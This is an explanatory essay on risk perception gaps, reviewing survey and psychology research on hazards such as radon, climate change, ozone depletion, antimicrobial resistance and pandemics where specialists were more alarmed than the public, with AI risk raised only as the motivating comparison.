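# Hazards that alarmed scientists more than the public, and whether AI risk resembles them

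## What is a risk perception gap, and when is it reversed?

A risk perception gap is a difference between specialists and the public in how serious they judge a hazard to be. Psychologists in the United States began measuring such differences in the 1970s, when engineers and regulators were struggling to reassure the public about nuclear reactors, pesticides and food additives. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) wrote of a "perception gap" between technical experts and opponents of nuclear power. They also warned that a gap does not show which side has the better estimate.

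Radiation provides examples of the gap in both directions. *Signed-up members of the at-risk register* (Sjöberg, 1996) describes a survey of the Swedish public and of experts who worked on nuclear waste. Most of the experts were satisfied with the current approach to the waste problem, but very few members of the public were. The gap is reversed for radon, a natural radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground and collects in houses. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimates in *Health Risk of Radon* that the gas causes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States, with an uncertainty range of 8,000 to 45,000. The agency's *National Radon Action Plan 2021-2025* states that most of the people who fall ill never knew they faced a risk.

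A risk perception gap is ordinary when the public is more alarmed than specialists, as with nuclear waste, and reversed when specialists are more alarmed, as with radon. The usual candidates for a reversed gap are climate change, ozone depletion, antimicrobial resistance (microbes evolving to survive the drugs that used to kill them) and pandemics.

A common reply to warnings about advanced AI is that people always overreact to new and frightening technologies. That reply is based on ordinary cases, where the public is more alarmed than scientists. If AI is a reversed case, where scientists are more alarmed, the reply is much weaker, though the danger could still turn out to be small.

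### How psychologists measured lay and expert judgments

The main tool is the psychometric method, in which people rate many hazards on many qualities and the researcher looks for patterns in the ratings. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein used it in *Rating the Risks* (1979). They gave a list of thirty activities and technologies to a small group of experts and three lay groups: members of the League of Women Voters (a civic organisation), college students, and members of a service club called the Active Club. Everyone ranked the items by risk, then gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others relative to it, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky.

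The lay groups agreed about many hazards, rating motorcycles and handguns as very risky and vaccinations and power mowers as fairly safe. The experts rated nuclear power, police work and mountain climbing as much less risky than the lay groups did, but they rated surgery, swimming, X-rays and electric power as more risky. So this early data set already contained reversed gaps, some of them for everyday hazards.

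The groups seem to have differed because the experts took "risk" to mean "deaths per year" and the laypeople took it to mean something wider. The researchers found technical estimates of annual deaths for 25 of the 30 items. The experts' risk ratings had a correlation of 0.92 with those estimates, where 1 would be a perfect match, while the correlation for the lay groups was between 0.50 and 0.62.

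The researchers had all four groups rate each hazard on nine qualities, such as whether people face it voluntarily, whether they can control it, whether the harm is immediate or delayed, and how much dread it arouses. The average ratings were much the same in every group, including the experts. But laypeople judged a hazard riskier the more dread it aroused and the more likely a mishap was to be fatal, while the experts' judgments of risk were unrelated to any of the nine qualities.

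Many of the nine qualities overlap. Risks that people run voluntarily, for instance, also tend to look familiar and controllable. Factor analysis uses this overlap to summarise the qualities with fewer numbers. It starts with a table of a group's average ratings, with one row per hazard and one column per quality, and computes how strongly each pair of columns is correlated. It then looks for a few weighted sums of the columns, called factors, that preserve most of the pattern in those correlations. A hazard's score on a factor has the form w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₉z₉, where each z is the hazard's standardised rating on one quality and each w is that quality's weight. Two factors were enough to represent the nine qualities, and they appeared to be the same two in each group.

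Slovic's review *Perception of Risk*, published in *Science* in 1987, made the two factors famous, using a larger exercise with 81 hazards and 18 qualities. The dread factor combines how uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and imposed a hazard seems. The unknown factor combines how unobservable, new and poorly understood by science it seems, and how delayed its harm is. Each hazard is plotted on a map with these two factors as axes, and nuclear power scores very high on both. Dread was the main predictor of lay attitudes. The higher a hazard scored on it, the riskier laypeople judged it and the more strictly they wanted government to regulate it. Expert judgments again followed expected annual deaths. Slovic thought that lay judgments took in legitimate concerns that the experts' definition of risk left out.

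The two factors predict fairly well which hazards a population will fear, but they are poor at predicting which people will fear them. In *Rating the Risks*, a combination of dread, severity and people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years predicted the average risk ratings of the League members and students with a correlation of 0.95, or about 90% of the variation between hazards. Sjöberg objected that using averages overstates how much the model explains. When he looked at individuals, the psychometric factors explained only about 20% of the variation in how risky people thought a hazard was, and perhaps 15% of the variation in how much they wanted someone to reduce it. Both findings can be right, because averaging over a group cancels the differences between its members, some of whom worry about nearly everything and others about almost nothing.

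### Amplification and attenuation

A map of qualities cannot show how a population came to be alarmed, or why it never did. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) proposed a framework for that process, with a central image taken from communications theory. An accident, a leak or a scientific finding sends out signals, which pass through "stations" that include the scientists who assess the risk, public agencies, the news media, activist groups, and friends and neighbours. Each station filters the signals, interprets them, attaches values to them and passes them on. The risk is amplified when the social response grows larger than the technical assessment would suggest, and attenuated when the response stays smaller. Radon was one of the paper's examples of attenuation, along with smoking and driving without a seat belt.

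Kasperson and colleagues thought that the volume of information, regardless of its accuracy, influences how the public responds to a risk, as do open disputes between experts, dramatic presentation and the symbolic associations of words. People also respond to what an event seems to say about the future. A train wreck can kill many people and cause little wider disturbance because people think they understand trains, while a minor accident in an unfamiliar kind of laboratory may cause great disturbance because people see it as a sign of worse to come. The effects can spread well beyond the original event. When Switzerland recalled 200 tons of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, French competitors were delighted at first, but then worldwide consumption of the cheese from all producers fell by more than a quarter.

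Some evidence supports the framework's account of the media's role. Slovic and colleagues described a comparison of two American newspapers with official death statistics. Diseases killed about 16 times as many people as accidents, yet the papers ran more than three times as many articles about accidents. Laypeople's estimates of how often each cause kills correlated with the coverage at about 0.70, and the correlation was stronger when the researchers held the true death rates constant. They were cautious about cause and effect, because coverage may shape what people believe, but editors may also print what their readers already care about.

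In their framework, Kasperson and colleagues denied that there is any "true" risk which society then distorts. But "amplified" implies a comparison, and in their own examples the comparison is with the technical assessment. It seems best to use the terms in that limited sense, without judging whether the assessment was complete. Some assessments plainly were not. In 1984, when the public was intensely worried about food and groundwater, the EPA assessed ethylene dibromide, a fumigant for soil and grain. It concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that emissions from leaded petrol were also a significant source. Public alarm had shaped the expert assessment before the public heard it, so the two sides of a gap are not always independent.

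Kasperson and colleagues also admitted that their framework was "fledgling" and could not yet explain why one hazard is amplified and another attenuated. It names the steps in the process, but explaining why alarm about a particular hazard stayed low requires looking at that hazard's history.

### Three ways to measure a gap

Researchers can ask people how likely a harm is (estimated probability) or how worried they are about a named hazard (stated concern). They can also measure how readily people think of the hazard unprompted and how much it affects votes, spending and behaviour (salience). The same people can score high on one of these measures and low on another for the same hazard.

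Suppose that an additive in the concrete of many bridges weakens with age, and that a pollster asks bridge engineers and the public the same questions. The example and all its numbers are invented.

| Measure | Engineers | Public | Direction of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average estimate of the chance of a deadly collapse within ten years | 5% | 15% | Ordinary |
| Share "very worried" when asked about the additive | 70% | 50% | Reversed |
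| Share who name it, unprompted, among the country's three greatest dangers | 40% | 1% | Reversed |

Both groups in this example are being consistent. The engineers think a collapse is less likely than the public does, but they worry more because they know that the same additive is in hundreds of bridges. Half the public says it is very worried when a pollster raises the subject, but hardly thinks about it afterwards. A journalist could truthfully report from the first row alone that the public fears the bridges more than the engineers do, or from the second row alone that the engineers fear them more.

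Each measure has a weakness, and probability estimates are very sensitive to how the question is worded. In an experiment cited by Slovic and colleagues, people who estimated influenza's death rate directly answered, on average, 393 deaths per 100,000 cases. Others were told that 80 million people catch influenza in a normal year and estimated how many of them die. Their average answer works out to 6 per 100,000. The wording alone changed the estimate by a factor of more than sixty, which is larger than many of the gaps that surveys report between experts and the public. A comparison based on differently worded questions is therefore very weak evidence of a gap between the two groups.

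Stated concern depends on whose risk the question is about. Sjöberg found that most people regard alcohol as a small risk to themselves and a considerable one to others, so "how worried are you?" and "how serious is this for the country?" may produce different gaps. Stated concern is also a poor measure of people's priorities. When people in his European project on radiation risk could say in their own words what worried them, many mentioned unemployment, even in Norway, where few people were out of work.

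Salience is a biased way to compare specialists with the public, because specialists work on their own hazard every day and will nearly always mention it more readily than other people do. Nuclear engineers surely think about nuclear waste more often than dentists do, but that difference is not a reversed gap. Low salience is more informative when one compares what the public says about a hazard with what it does about it.

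### Does the contrast between experts and the public hold up?

The popular belief that experts and laypeople judge risk in fundamentally different ways rests on limited evidence. Rowe and Wright (2001), in *Differences in expert and lay judgements of risk*, reviewed the nine existing empirical studies and found little support for the idea that experts judge risk differently from the public, or more accurately. Wright, Bolger and Rowe, in *An empirical test of the relative validity of expert and lay judgements*, identified only one earlier test of accuracy, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, with a mixed group of 15 experts. Those experts came closer to the true death rates than the laypeople did, but 15 people is a small sample for a general claim about expertise.

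Rowe and Wright also objected that the later studies did not separate expertise from social background. In Sjöberg's surveys, women worried more than men about most risks, and people with lower incomes and less education tended to rate most risks higher. So if a panel of experts consists largely of well-paid men with degrees, some of the gap between them and the public would appear even if they knew nothing about the hazard. A fair test would compare experts with laypeople of the same sex, age, income and schooling.

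Sjöberg's own position is narrower and, on this evidence, more convincing. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm and how they can misinform risk communication* (2006) argues that experts perceive risk much as the public does, except that they judge a risk to be drastically smaller when they are responsible for managing it. His Swedish nuclear waste experts fit that description. They rated non-nuclear risks at the same level as the public did, including radon in homes, which is also a radiation hazard, so whatever made them calm about nuclear waste was specific to waste. The reversed gap over radon is therefore between the public and the people who study radon's effects on health, since the nuclear waste experts did not show it.

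It is harder to explain why the people who manage a hazard are so calm about it. They may know more about it than the public does. Sjöberg suspected that familiarity and a sense of their own competence played a part. Self-selection is another possibility, since someone who thinks nuclear waste is very dangerous is unlikely to make a career of storing it. In that case, the experts' confidence came before their expertise and is weak evidence of safety. Self-selection could also contribute to reversed gaps, because people may choose to study a hazard that already frightens them. A survey taken at one moment cannot separate these explanations. Researchers would need to know what the specialists believed before they entered the field, or what changed their minds once they were in it.

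## In which hazards were scientists more alarmed than the public?

Researchers have come close to asking specialists and the public the same questions at the same time only about climate change. For ozone depletion, antimicrobial resistance and pandemics, the comparison has to draw on expert rankings, death estimates, official risk registers and opinion polls that asked different questions. Around 1990, the EPA made the best-known comparison across many hazards by setting its experts' priorities beside public opinion.

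### The EPA's priorities and the public's

In 1986 and 1987, about 75 of the US Environmental Protection Agency's senior managers and staff compared 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained after existing controls. Their report, *Unfinished Business*, concluded that the agency's priorities followed public opinion more closely than estimated risk. Leslie Roberts reported in *Science* in 1990 that the agency had spent several billion dollars on cleaning up waste in 1987, but only several million on indoor air pollution and climate change.

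William Reilly, who became head of the EPA in 1989, asked its Science Advisory Board to check the ranking. The board set up a committee of 39 scientists, engineers and managers from outside the agency. Their report, *Reducing Risk* (1990), listed four high risks to nature and human welfare: habitat destruction, species loss, ozone depletion and climate change. All four covered very large areas, would take a long time to put right, and had some irreversible effects. The committee put oil spills in its lowest group because ecosystems usually recover from them. A separate list of high risks to human health included indoor air pollution, including radon.

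The figures for the public come from the Roper Organization, a polling company. In early 1988 and again in early 1990, it interviewed national samples of adults in their homes and asked how serious they considered each of 29 environmental problems. Two Roper executives, Thomas Miller and Edward Keller, described the results in EPA Journal's *Setting Environmental Priorities* (1991).

| Problem | Science Advisory Board, 1990 | Public, "very serious", 1988 | Public, "very serious", 1990 |
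|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites in use | Not on the high-risk lists | No figure | 67% |
| Ozone depletion | High risk | 47% | 60% |
| Oil spills | Low risk | 38% | 60% |
| Climate change ("greenhouse effect") | High risk | 33% | 48% |
| Radon | High risk, within indoor air pollution | No figure | 17% |

Miller and Keller wrote that small and declining numbers of Americans were concerned about radon, but they gave no percentage. The 17% figure comes from a later table, *Comparing perceptions of risk*, which also lists 66% for hazardous waste sites, while Roper's own account gives 67%.

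Radon is the clearest case in these figures of a hazard that alarmed scientists more than the public. Climate change is a weaker example than its reputation suggests. Roberts wrote that it stood near the bottom of the public's list, but by early 1990, 48% of Americans called it very serious. It could still have ranked no higher than eighteenth of the 29 problems, because by Roper's count majorities called 17 of them very serious. Ozone depletion tied with oil spills for fifth.

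The board didn't answer Roper's questionnaire, so we can compare only how the two groups ranked the problems, and they may have used different standards. The board gave damage to ecosystems as much weight as damage to health. When Roper asked Americans in August 1990 for the major reason to protect the environment, nearly three quarters chose people's health and a fifth chose natural places and things. Someone who cares mainly about health could agree with the board about every fact and still rank climate change lower than the board did.

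The wording of the questions also affected how serious people considered a problem. Roper asked one sample about "solid waste created by people's litter and trash", and 51% called it very serious. It asked another about "non-hazardous waste sites such as trash from households and industry", and 31% did. That 20-point difference is larger than the rise in concern about the greenhouse effect between 1988 and 1990. Unlike "radon", the term "hazardous waste sites" includes a word for danger, so wording probably accounts for some of the 50-point gap between them, though hardly all of it.

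### Climate change

The Pew Research Center came closer to a matched comparison by asking the public and members of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS), a large general scientific society, the same questions. *Elaborating on the Views of AAAS Scientists, Issue by Issue* reports that 77% of the scientists called climate change a very serious problem, compared with 46% of American adults in 2015. Among the scientists, 87% blamed human activity for warming, compared with 50% of the public.

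The comparison was imperfect because Pew asked the public about "global warming" and the scientists about "climate change", and because most AAAS members are not climate specialists. Neither problem seems large enough to produce a 31-point difference. The figure for Earth scientists in the sample was the same as for the other scientists (77%), and the public's figure had never risen above 47% in Pew's polls.

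The scientists Pew surveyed were much calmer than the public about genetically modified food, which 88% of them and 37% of the public considered safe, and about food grown with pesticides (68% and 28%). It is therefore also unlikely that Pew had simply surveyed an anxious group. However, the scientists were more worried about population growth, which 82% of them and 59% of the public said would be a major problem because food and resources would run short. Population growth therefore belongs on any list of hazards that alarmed scientists more than the public, although such lists seldom include it.

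A later comparison used real climate specialists. In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed researchers who helped write a report by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, and in March 2022 YouGov put some of the same questions to 1,000 American adults.

| Answer | Climate report authors | US adults |
|---|---|---|
| Global warming is a "crisis" | 88% | 61% |
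| Expect to see catastrophic impacts in their lifetime | 66% | 25% |
| Feel anxiety, grief or other distress about it | 61% | 35% |
| Have reconsidered whether to have children | 17% | 18% |

The gap is widest on the question closest to a probability estimate, and it disappears on the question about having children. But only 92 of the 233 authors replied to *Nature*, and the most worried may have been the most willing to reply. About 61 of the 92 expected catastrophe in their lifetime. If none of the 141 who didn't reply expected it, the share among all 233 would be about 26%, almost the same as the public's. That is very unlikely, given how widely scientists agreed in Pew's larger survey, but it shows that the exact size of the 41-point gap is unreliable.

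Climate Science Breakthrough's *Climate Science Translated*, an undated survey, similarly found that 88% of climate scientists were pessimistic about the next 20 years, compared with 39% of the public. The organisation that commissioned it wants to move people to act on climate change, so the survey's figures deserve less weight than Pew's.

There is no equally good survey of scientists from the past year, but there are new figures for the public. In the Pew survey behind *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026), 48% of Americans said warming was mostly caused by human activity and 17% were not sure, according to the National Center for Science Education's *The latest Pew Research Center survey on climate change* (2026). That is about where the public stood a decade earlier. *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026),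 from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, put the share at 59% in an April 2026 survey. If scientists still answer as they did in Pew's earlier survey, the gap on this question is 39 points using Pew's figure for the public and 28 points using the Yale and George Mason figure.

Outside the United States, concern is wide but moderate. Gallup interviewed more than 143,000 people in 140 countries and territories during 2025 for Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Alone together* (2026). Three quarters called climate change a threat to their country over the next 20 years, the highest share since the poll began in 2019, but only 40% called it a very serious one. Climate change also ranked behind road accidents and violent crime among people's daily worries.

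The same poll suggests that people overestimate how complacent others are. In high-income countries, 49% said climate change was a very serious threat, but only 20% believed that most of their compatriots thought so. So the impression that scientists are alarmed and the public is indifferent is poor evidence of a gap between them, even on climate change, where surveys have found one.

One recent series of surveys seems to contradict this. The French insurer AXA asks "experts" and the public to rank the risks that will matter most in the next five to ten years. In AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2026), climate change ranked first for the public and second for the experts, and 76% of the public felt vulnerable to it in their daily lives, compared with 63% of the experts. On that measure, the public was more worried than the experts, which is the usual pattern.

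But the experts are not climate scientists. According to AXA's *Future Risks Report* (2025), 82% of them worked at AXA, mainly in risk management, and the company included all staff who answered, whatever their specialism. Most of the rest worked in financial services. The panellists have secure professional jobs, so they may feel less exposed to floods and heat than the average person in Nigeria or Brazil, two of the countries where AXA surveyed the public. The AXA figures are useful for following opinion among professional risk managers, but they are not evidence against a gap between climate scientists and the public.

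### Ozone depletion

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. For a short time, a few chemists were alarmed about ozone depletion when almost nobody else had heard of it.

The public caught up very quickly. In a comparison of the international agreements on ozone and climate, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote that American consumers responded to the warnings by cutting their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. They did so before the federal government banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978, while scientists were still arguing about how much ozone the gases would destroy. Roll-on deodorants and pump sprays made it easy to switch, so the drop in demand does not prove that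 people were deeply concerned. But millions of people changed what they bought, which would be unlikely if they had paid the issue little attention.

The public also reported high concern about the ozone layer by the time of the EPA's comparison. Besides the 60% of Americans in Roper's poll, 56% of people in a British government survey of May 1989 said they were very worried about it, compared with 44% for climate change. Every time Gallup asked, more Americans said they worried "a great deal" about ozone than about global warming, by 51% to 35% in 1989, 44% to 34% in 1999, and 49% to 40% in 2000.

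The specialists' level of alarm also changed. In 1991 Reilly described a new NASA study that found nearly 5% less ozone over the United States than in 1978, almost twice the loss scientists had assumed a few months earlier. The EPA calculated that this could cause 200,000 additional American deaths from skin cancer over the next 50 years, 21 times its earlier forecast. So most Americans had already called the problem very serious when the official estimate of deaths was about a twentieth of the new one. If the public was less alarmed than the experts at that point, it was because the experts had just become more alarmed.

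It is hard to guess whether scientists or the public were more alarmed about ozone depletion by 2000. Rich countries had almost stopped producing CFCs under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting gases, so specialists had good reason to think the worst was over. But the Antarctic ozone hole was still close to its largest size. Without a survey of atmospheric scientists from those years, ozone is at best a case where scientists were briefly more alarmed than the public, in the 1970s. It seems a better example of the public listening to scientists early.

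### Antimicrobial resistance

Specialists base their case for alarm about antimicrobial resistance mainly on how many people it kills. The most thorough estimate comes from the Global Research on Antimicrobial Resistance project, whose researchers published figures for 2021 in *The Lancet* in 2024. They estimated that about 1.14 million fewer people would have died in 2021 if every drug-resistant bacterial infection had been treatable with drugs, and 4.71 million fewer if those infections had not happened at all. Even the smaller figure exceeds the deaths from malaria, or from HIV/AIDS, in the same year. The researchers forecast 39 million deaths between 2025 and 2050, again counting only those that would be avoided if the infections were treatable.

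Medically trained officials had been warning about antimicrobial resistance for some time. In 2013 Sally Davies, then England's chief medical officer, called it a catastrophic threat and wanted it on the government's register of national risks. In 2019 the World Health Organization (WHO) listed it among ten threats to global health.

The public knew much less about antibiotic resistance. In 2015 the WHO surveyed about 10,000 people in 12 countries. It found that 64% believed antibiotics could treat colds and flu, which are caused by viruses and do not respond to antibiotics. And 76% thought that resistance happens when the human body gets used to the drugs, when in fact the bacteria change. In a 2022 European Commission survey, only half of the Europeans questioned knew that antibiotics do not work on viruses.

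These answers measure what people knew about resistance, not how much it alarmed them. Microbiologists will always know more about it than everyone else, and a person can misunderstand resistance completely and still be terrified of it. Another answer in the WHO survey is a better guide to concern: 64% of respondents believed that medical experts would solve the problem before it became too serious. The public was reassured by its faith in experts, who were themselves the most worried. Davies and the WHO were saying at the time that medicine was losing ground and that governments had to act.

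Surveys that rank global threats often leave out drug resistance. AXA's 2025 list had 25 risks, five of them medical: chronic illness, long-term exposure to harmful substances, pandemics, changing health practices, and medical innovation. Neither AXA's experts nor the public could have chosen drug resistance, so the ranking is not evidence of how the public views it. The omission suggests that the hazard does not come readily to mind even among people who compile lists of dangers professionally. Specialists are probably more concerned than the public about antimicrobial resistance, but no survey has yet measured this by asking both groups the same question.

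### Pandemics before and after COVID-19

Specialists in infectious disease gave prominent warnings about a pandemic before 2020. The WHO included influenza in its list of ten threats for 2019. In September of that year the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the WHO and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. The British government had treated pandemic influenza as the most severe risk on its public register for about a decade. The register's 2017 edition gave a possible toll of up to 750,000 deaths in the United Kingdom.

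In the same edition of the register, the government assessed new infectious diseases other than influenza separately, and expected an outbreak to kill up to about 100 people. COVID-19, which belonged in that category, killed more than 200,000 people in the United Kingdom. Specialists had been right to fear a pandemic, but the officials who quantified the risk had prepared for one caused by influenza.

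Before COVID-19, most people outside the field ranked the danger of infectious disease much lower than specialists did. In spring 2014, Pew asked people in 44 countries to choose the greatest danger in the world from a list of five. Fewer than one in ten Americans chose "AIDS and other infectious diseases", although it was the top answer in several African countries. Professional risk managers were not much more concerned than the American public. Olano (2020), in *Pandemic overtakes climate change as top risk*, reported that only 23% of AXA's experts had named pandemics as a major emerging risk in 2019, putting pandemics in eighth place.

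Different groups ranked different lists, so the evidence is weaker than it is for climate change. Someone who chose terrorism or nuclear weapons as the world's greatest danger could also take pandemics seriously. But the rankings do show that people gave pandemics little priority when they had to choose.

COVID-19 removed the difference between scientists' and the public's alarm about pandemics within months. By spring 2020, 79% of Americans told Pew that the spread of infectious diseases was a major threat to their country, and 56% of AXA's experts named pandemics, which rose from eighth place to first.

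Since then, concern about pandemics has fallen faster among risk managers than among the public. Pandemics dropped out of the AXA experts' top ten in 2025, while Atlas Magazine lists them fifth for the general population in both 2024 and 2025. The World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), which also uses a broad panel of experts, ranked infectious diseases 27th. If "expert" means someone who manages risks in general, the gap over pandemics now follows the usual pattern, with the public more worried than the experts.

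Part of that new gap comes from who is on the AXA panel. Pandemics were still sixth for its experts in Asia, the Pacific and the Middle East, seventh in the Americas and ninth in Africa. They had left the top ten only in Europe, but Europeans made up nearly half of the panel. Women in the general population ranked pandemics third, higher than the public as a whole did, and most of the experts were men, so Rowe and Wright's objection about social background applies here too. An insurance manager's opinion is also not evidence of what virologists think. Only a survey of infectious disease specialists, with the same list of risks, would show whether they too have become calmer than the public or are still more alarmed.

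### How strong is the evidence for each gap?

| Hazard | Measure on which the gap was reversed | Period | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | Stated concern, and expectation of catastrophe within one's lifetime | About 2014 to 2022; probably still reversed | Strong that a gap existed, mainly in the United States; its exact size is uncertain |
| Antimicrobial resistance | Probably concern and salience; surveys have measured mainly knowledge | From about 2013 | Moderate for low public awareness, weak for low concern |
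| Pandemics | Priority among other threats | Before 2020; ordinary since then if risk managers count as experts | Moderate before 2020, from unmatched rankings; weak for infectious disease specialists since |
| Ozone depletion | Early awareness only | Briefly after 1974 | Weak; by 1990 public concern was high |

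## What do these hazards have in common, and how does each feature hold back alarm?

Climate change, ozone depletion, antimicrobial resistance and pandemics are physically very different, but people who group them together usually mention the same four features, which make up the profile. Specialists notice the hazard first, nobody can see it, it harms scattered people much later, and most of the public agrees that it is serious but rarely thinks about it. Stated this loosely, the features would fit many hazards, so each needs a criterion that some hazards fail.

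| Feature | A hazard has this feature if | A hazard that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Concern starts with specialists | The first warnings come from instruments, models or laboratory work, before any lay complaint | Aircraft noise: residents complain before anyone measures it |
| Invisibility | An exposed person cannot detect it unaided | Wood smoke: people see and smell it |
| Diffuse and delayed victims | Nobody can tie an identifiable person to the cause when the decision is made | A mine collapse: rescuers know who is underground |
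| Low salience despite stated agreement | Most people call it serious when asked, but few raise it themselves | Violent crime: people bring it up unprompted |

Not all four features can explain why alarm stays low. Low salience is itself a kind of low alarm, so calling it the cause would be circular, although it can sustain itself once it exists. If the first warnings come from laboratories, specialists will be more worried than the public at the start almost by definition. That leaves invisibility and scattered, delayed victims as the main explanations. These features also have to affect the public more than they affect specialists, because a feature that calmed everyone equally would not produce a gap.

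### Learning about a danger from experience or from statistics

The psychologist Elke Weber (2006) tried to explain why climate scientists worry more about climate change than everyone else does. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, she argued that people come to feel at risk either by living through bad outcomes or by reading a statistical description of the danger, which usually moves them less.

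Her main evidence comes from two experiments she ran with Shafir and Blais. People chose one of two decks of cards and then drew a card from it for real money. In one deck, all 50 cards paid $9. In the other, 45 cards paid $10 and 5 paid nothing, which also averages $9. In the first experiment, people learned what the decks contained by drawing and replacing cards for as long as they liked. In the second, they saw pie charts of the payments and the odds. Only 24% of those who had drawn cards chose the certain $9, compared with 72% of those who had seen the charts. The researchers tested five such pairs, each with the same average payment for both decks.

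| Certain amount | Gamble | Chose the certain amount after drawing cards | Chose it after seeing the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 90% chance of $10 | 24% | 72% |
| $1 | 10% chance of $10 | 68% | 40% |
| $1 | 50% chance of $2 | 58% | 24% |
| $3 | 50% chance of $6 | 39% | 25% |
| $6 | 50% chance of $12 | 42% | 45% |

Weber's explanation is that people who learn from experience give rare outcomes too little weight. Some never encounter the rare outcome. Someone who draws ten cards from the mixed $10 deck has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of never drawing a card that pays nothing. People also give recent draws more weight than older ones, and a rare outcome is seldom recent. After one happens, people give it too much weight for a while, so experience makes them calm most of the time and very worried just after a disaster.

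The second row of the table supports this explanation. The rare outcome was a $10 win, and people who had drawn cards were less willing to gamble on it. The third row fits Weber's explanation less well. Neither outcome was rare, but the two groups still differed by 34 points, so something besides rarity affected their choices.

Weber thought that most people, even farmers and fishermen, had too little experience of serious harm from global warming to feel alarmed. She thought climate scientists were more alarmed because some of them saw the effects first-hand in the Arctic or on Pacific islands, and because they had more and better data and were trained to trust statistics and models.

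The same theory can explain why experts are sometimes calmer than the public. Weber wrote that parents who look up the side effects of a common childhood vaccine learn that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure, and some then refuse the vaccine. Their doctor knows the same figure but also remembers thousands of uneventful injections. A doctor who has vaccinated 5,000 children has about a 70% chance of never having seen a seizure.

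But the parents overreacted to a rare danger because they had only read about it, and most people have only read about climate change too. From the card experiments alone, we would expect the public to be more alarmed than scientists. Weber's conclusion holds only if people ignore what they read and judge by their own uneventful lives. The cards also model a rare event, while climate scientists consider continued warming likely, so the cards are a better model of a flood in one particular town than of climate change as a whole. The experiments make it plausible that a lack of bad experiences keeps people calm, but they do not show that this caused the gap in alarm over climate change.

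### Why invisibility can calm people or frighten them

The German sociologist Ulrich Beck (1986) pointed out that people could smell and see the hazards of a medieval city, while modern hazards usually escape the senses. His examples were toxins in food and the nuclear threat, but people do not ignore either of these.

Research on risk perception has generally found that invisibility makes a hazard more frightening. Researchers group invisibility with novelty and delay under the "unknown" factor. Weber noted that radiation and chemicals score high on this factor partly because they can kill people without their knowing. A lecture slide from Columbia University's *Perception of risk* (2004) lists undetectable and delayed hazards as "more risky" and hazards that are diffuse in space and time as "less risky". If that is right, invisibility and delay should raise alarm, and only diffuseness should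 lower it.

The contradiction is smaller if we separate the time before a warning from the time after it. Before anyone gives a warning, an invisible hazard cannot worry the people exposed to it. In 1984 Stanley Watras, an engineer at a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, kept setting off the plant's radiation alarms, and the source was radon in his house. His family had been living with it without noticing. Specialists with instruments could detect the danger when residents could not, and this alone is enough to start a reversed gap.

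A warning about a hazard people cannot see may frighten them or leave them unmoved. Radioactive waste frightened many people and radon frightened few, although both are invisible and involve radiation. So invisibility can explain why specialists worry first, but some other difference between hazards must explain why the public stays calm after a warning.

People can easily see the effects of climate change without seeing the cause. Anyone can feel a heatwave, but nobody can tell from one hot week that the average temperature has risen by a degree, or why. *What shapes perceptions of climate change?* (Weber, 2010) describes climate change as a slow change in average conditions that people find hard to track from personal experience. In a newspaper essay that he reprinted in his Random House blog post *It's The End Of The World As We Know It* (2006), the psychologist Daniel Gilbert compared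 it to a refrigerator whose hum rises in pitch over several weeks without anyone in the kitchen noticing.

### Delay

People generally give less weight to a harm the later it comes. Economists often assume that this weight falls by a constant percentage for each year of delay. Experiments suggest that the first delay matters much more than later ones, a pattern called hyperbolic discounting. Suppose a harm D years away feels 1/(1 + D) times as bad as the same harm today. It then feels half as bad if it is one year away, a sixth as bad at five years, and a seventh as bad at six, so the sixth year of delay makes much less difference than the first. Under such a rule, people readily put off paying for protection, because they would pay now and benefit later.

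Weber objected that this formula mostly restates the behaviour it is supposed to explain. She preferred the explanation that people imagine distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. Coastal flooding in 30 or 50 years is a general idea to most people, but a hurricane due tomorrow makes them think of their own roof and street, and those concrete details arouse fear.

Dutt and Gonzalez's experiment on climate decisions suggests that the effect of delay depends on how people learn about a risk. People who read a description took the risky option more often when the consequences came later, and more often when the cost was smaller. Among people who learned by experience, neither timing nor cost had any effect. This may help resolve the difficulty in Weber's argument. Descriptions make people overreact to some rare dangers, such as a vaccine's side effects next week, but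 the same people may heavily discount a described danger that is decades away.

### Victims whom nobody can name

Psychologists have often reported that people do more for one identifiable victim than for many anonymous ones. In the best-known experiment, Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic (2007) paid people $5 to fill in a survey and then asked them to donate some of the money to a charity. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, while those who read statistics about hunger affecting millions of Africans gave $1.14. Those who received both gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to Rokia's story seemed to reduce donations.

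The effect now looks much weaker than it did in 2007. Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the experiment in 2023 with about 1,000 people and found no difference between responses to the identified girl and responses to the statistics. An earlier analysis by Lee and Feeley, combining many such experiments, had found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and the help people gave. An effect that small can support few claims about climate change or drug resistance.

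Slovic has also argued that people's feelings don't grow in proportion to the size of a disaster. In an interview with Climate Access, a climate communication organisation, he described two forms of this "psychic numbing". In the milder form, each additional death adds less concern than the one before. If concern grew with the square root of the number of deaths, for example, 100 deaths would cause only ten times as much concern as one, and the 101st would add a twentieth as much as the first. In the more severe form, people stop picturing the human beings behind the number, and concern collapses.

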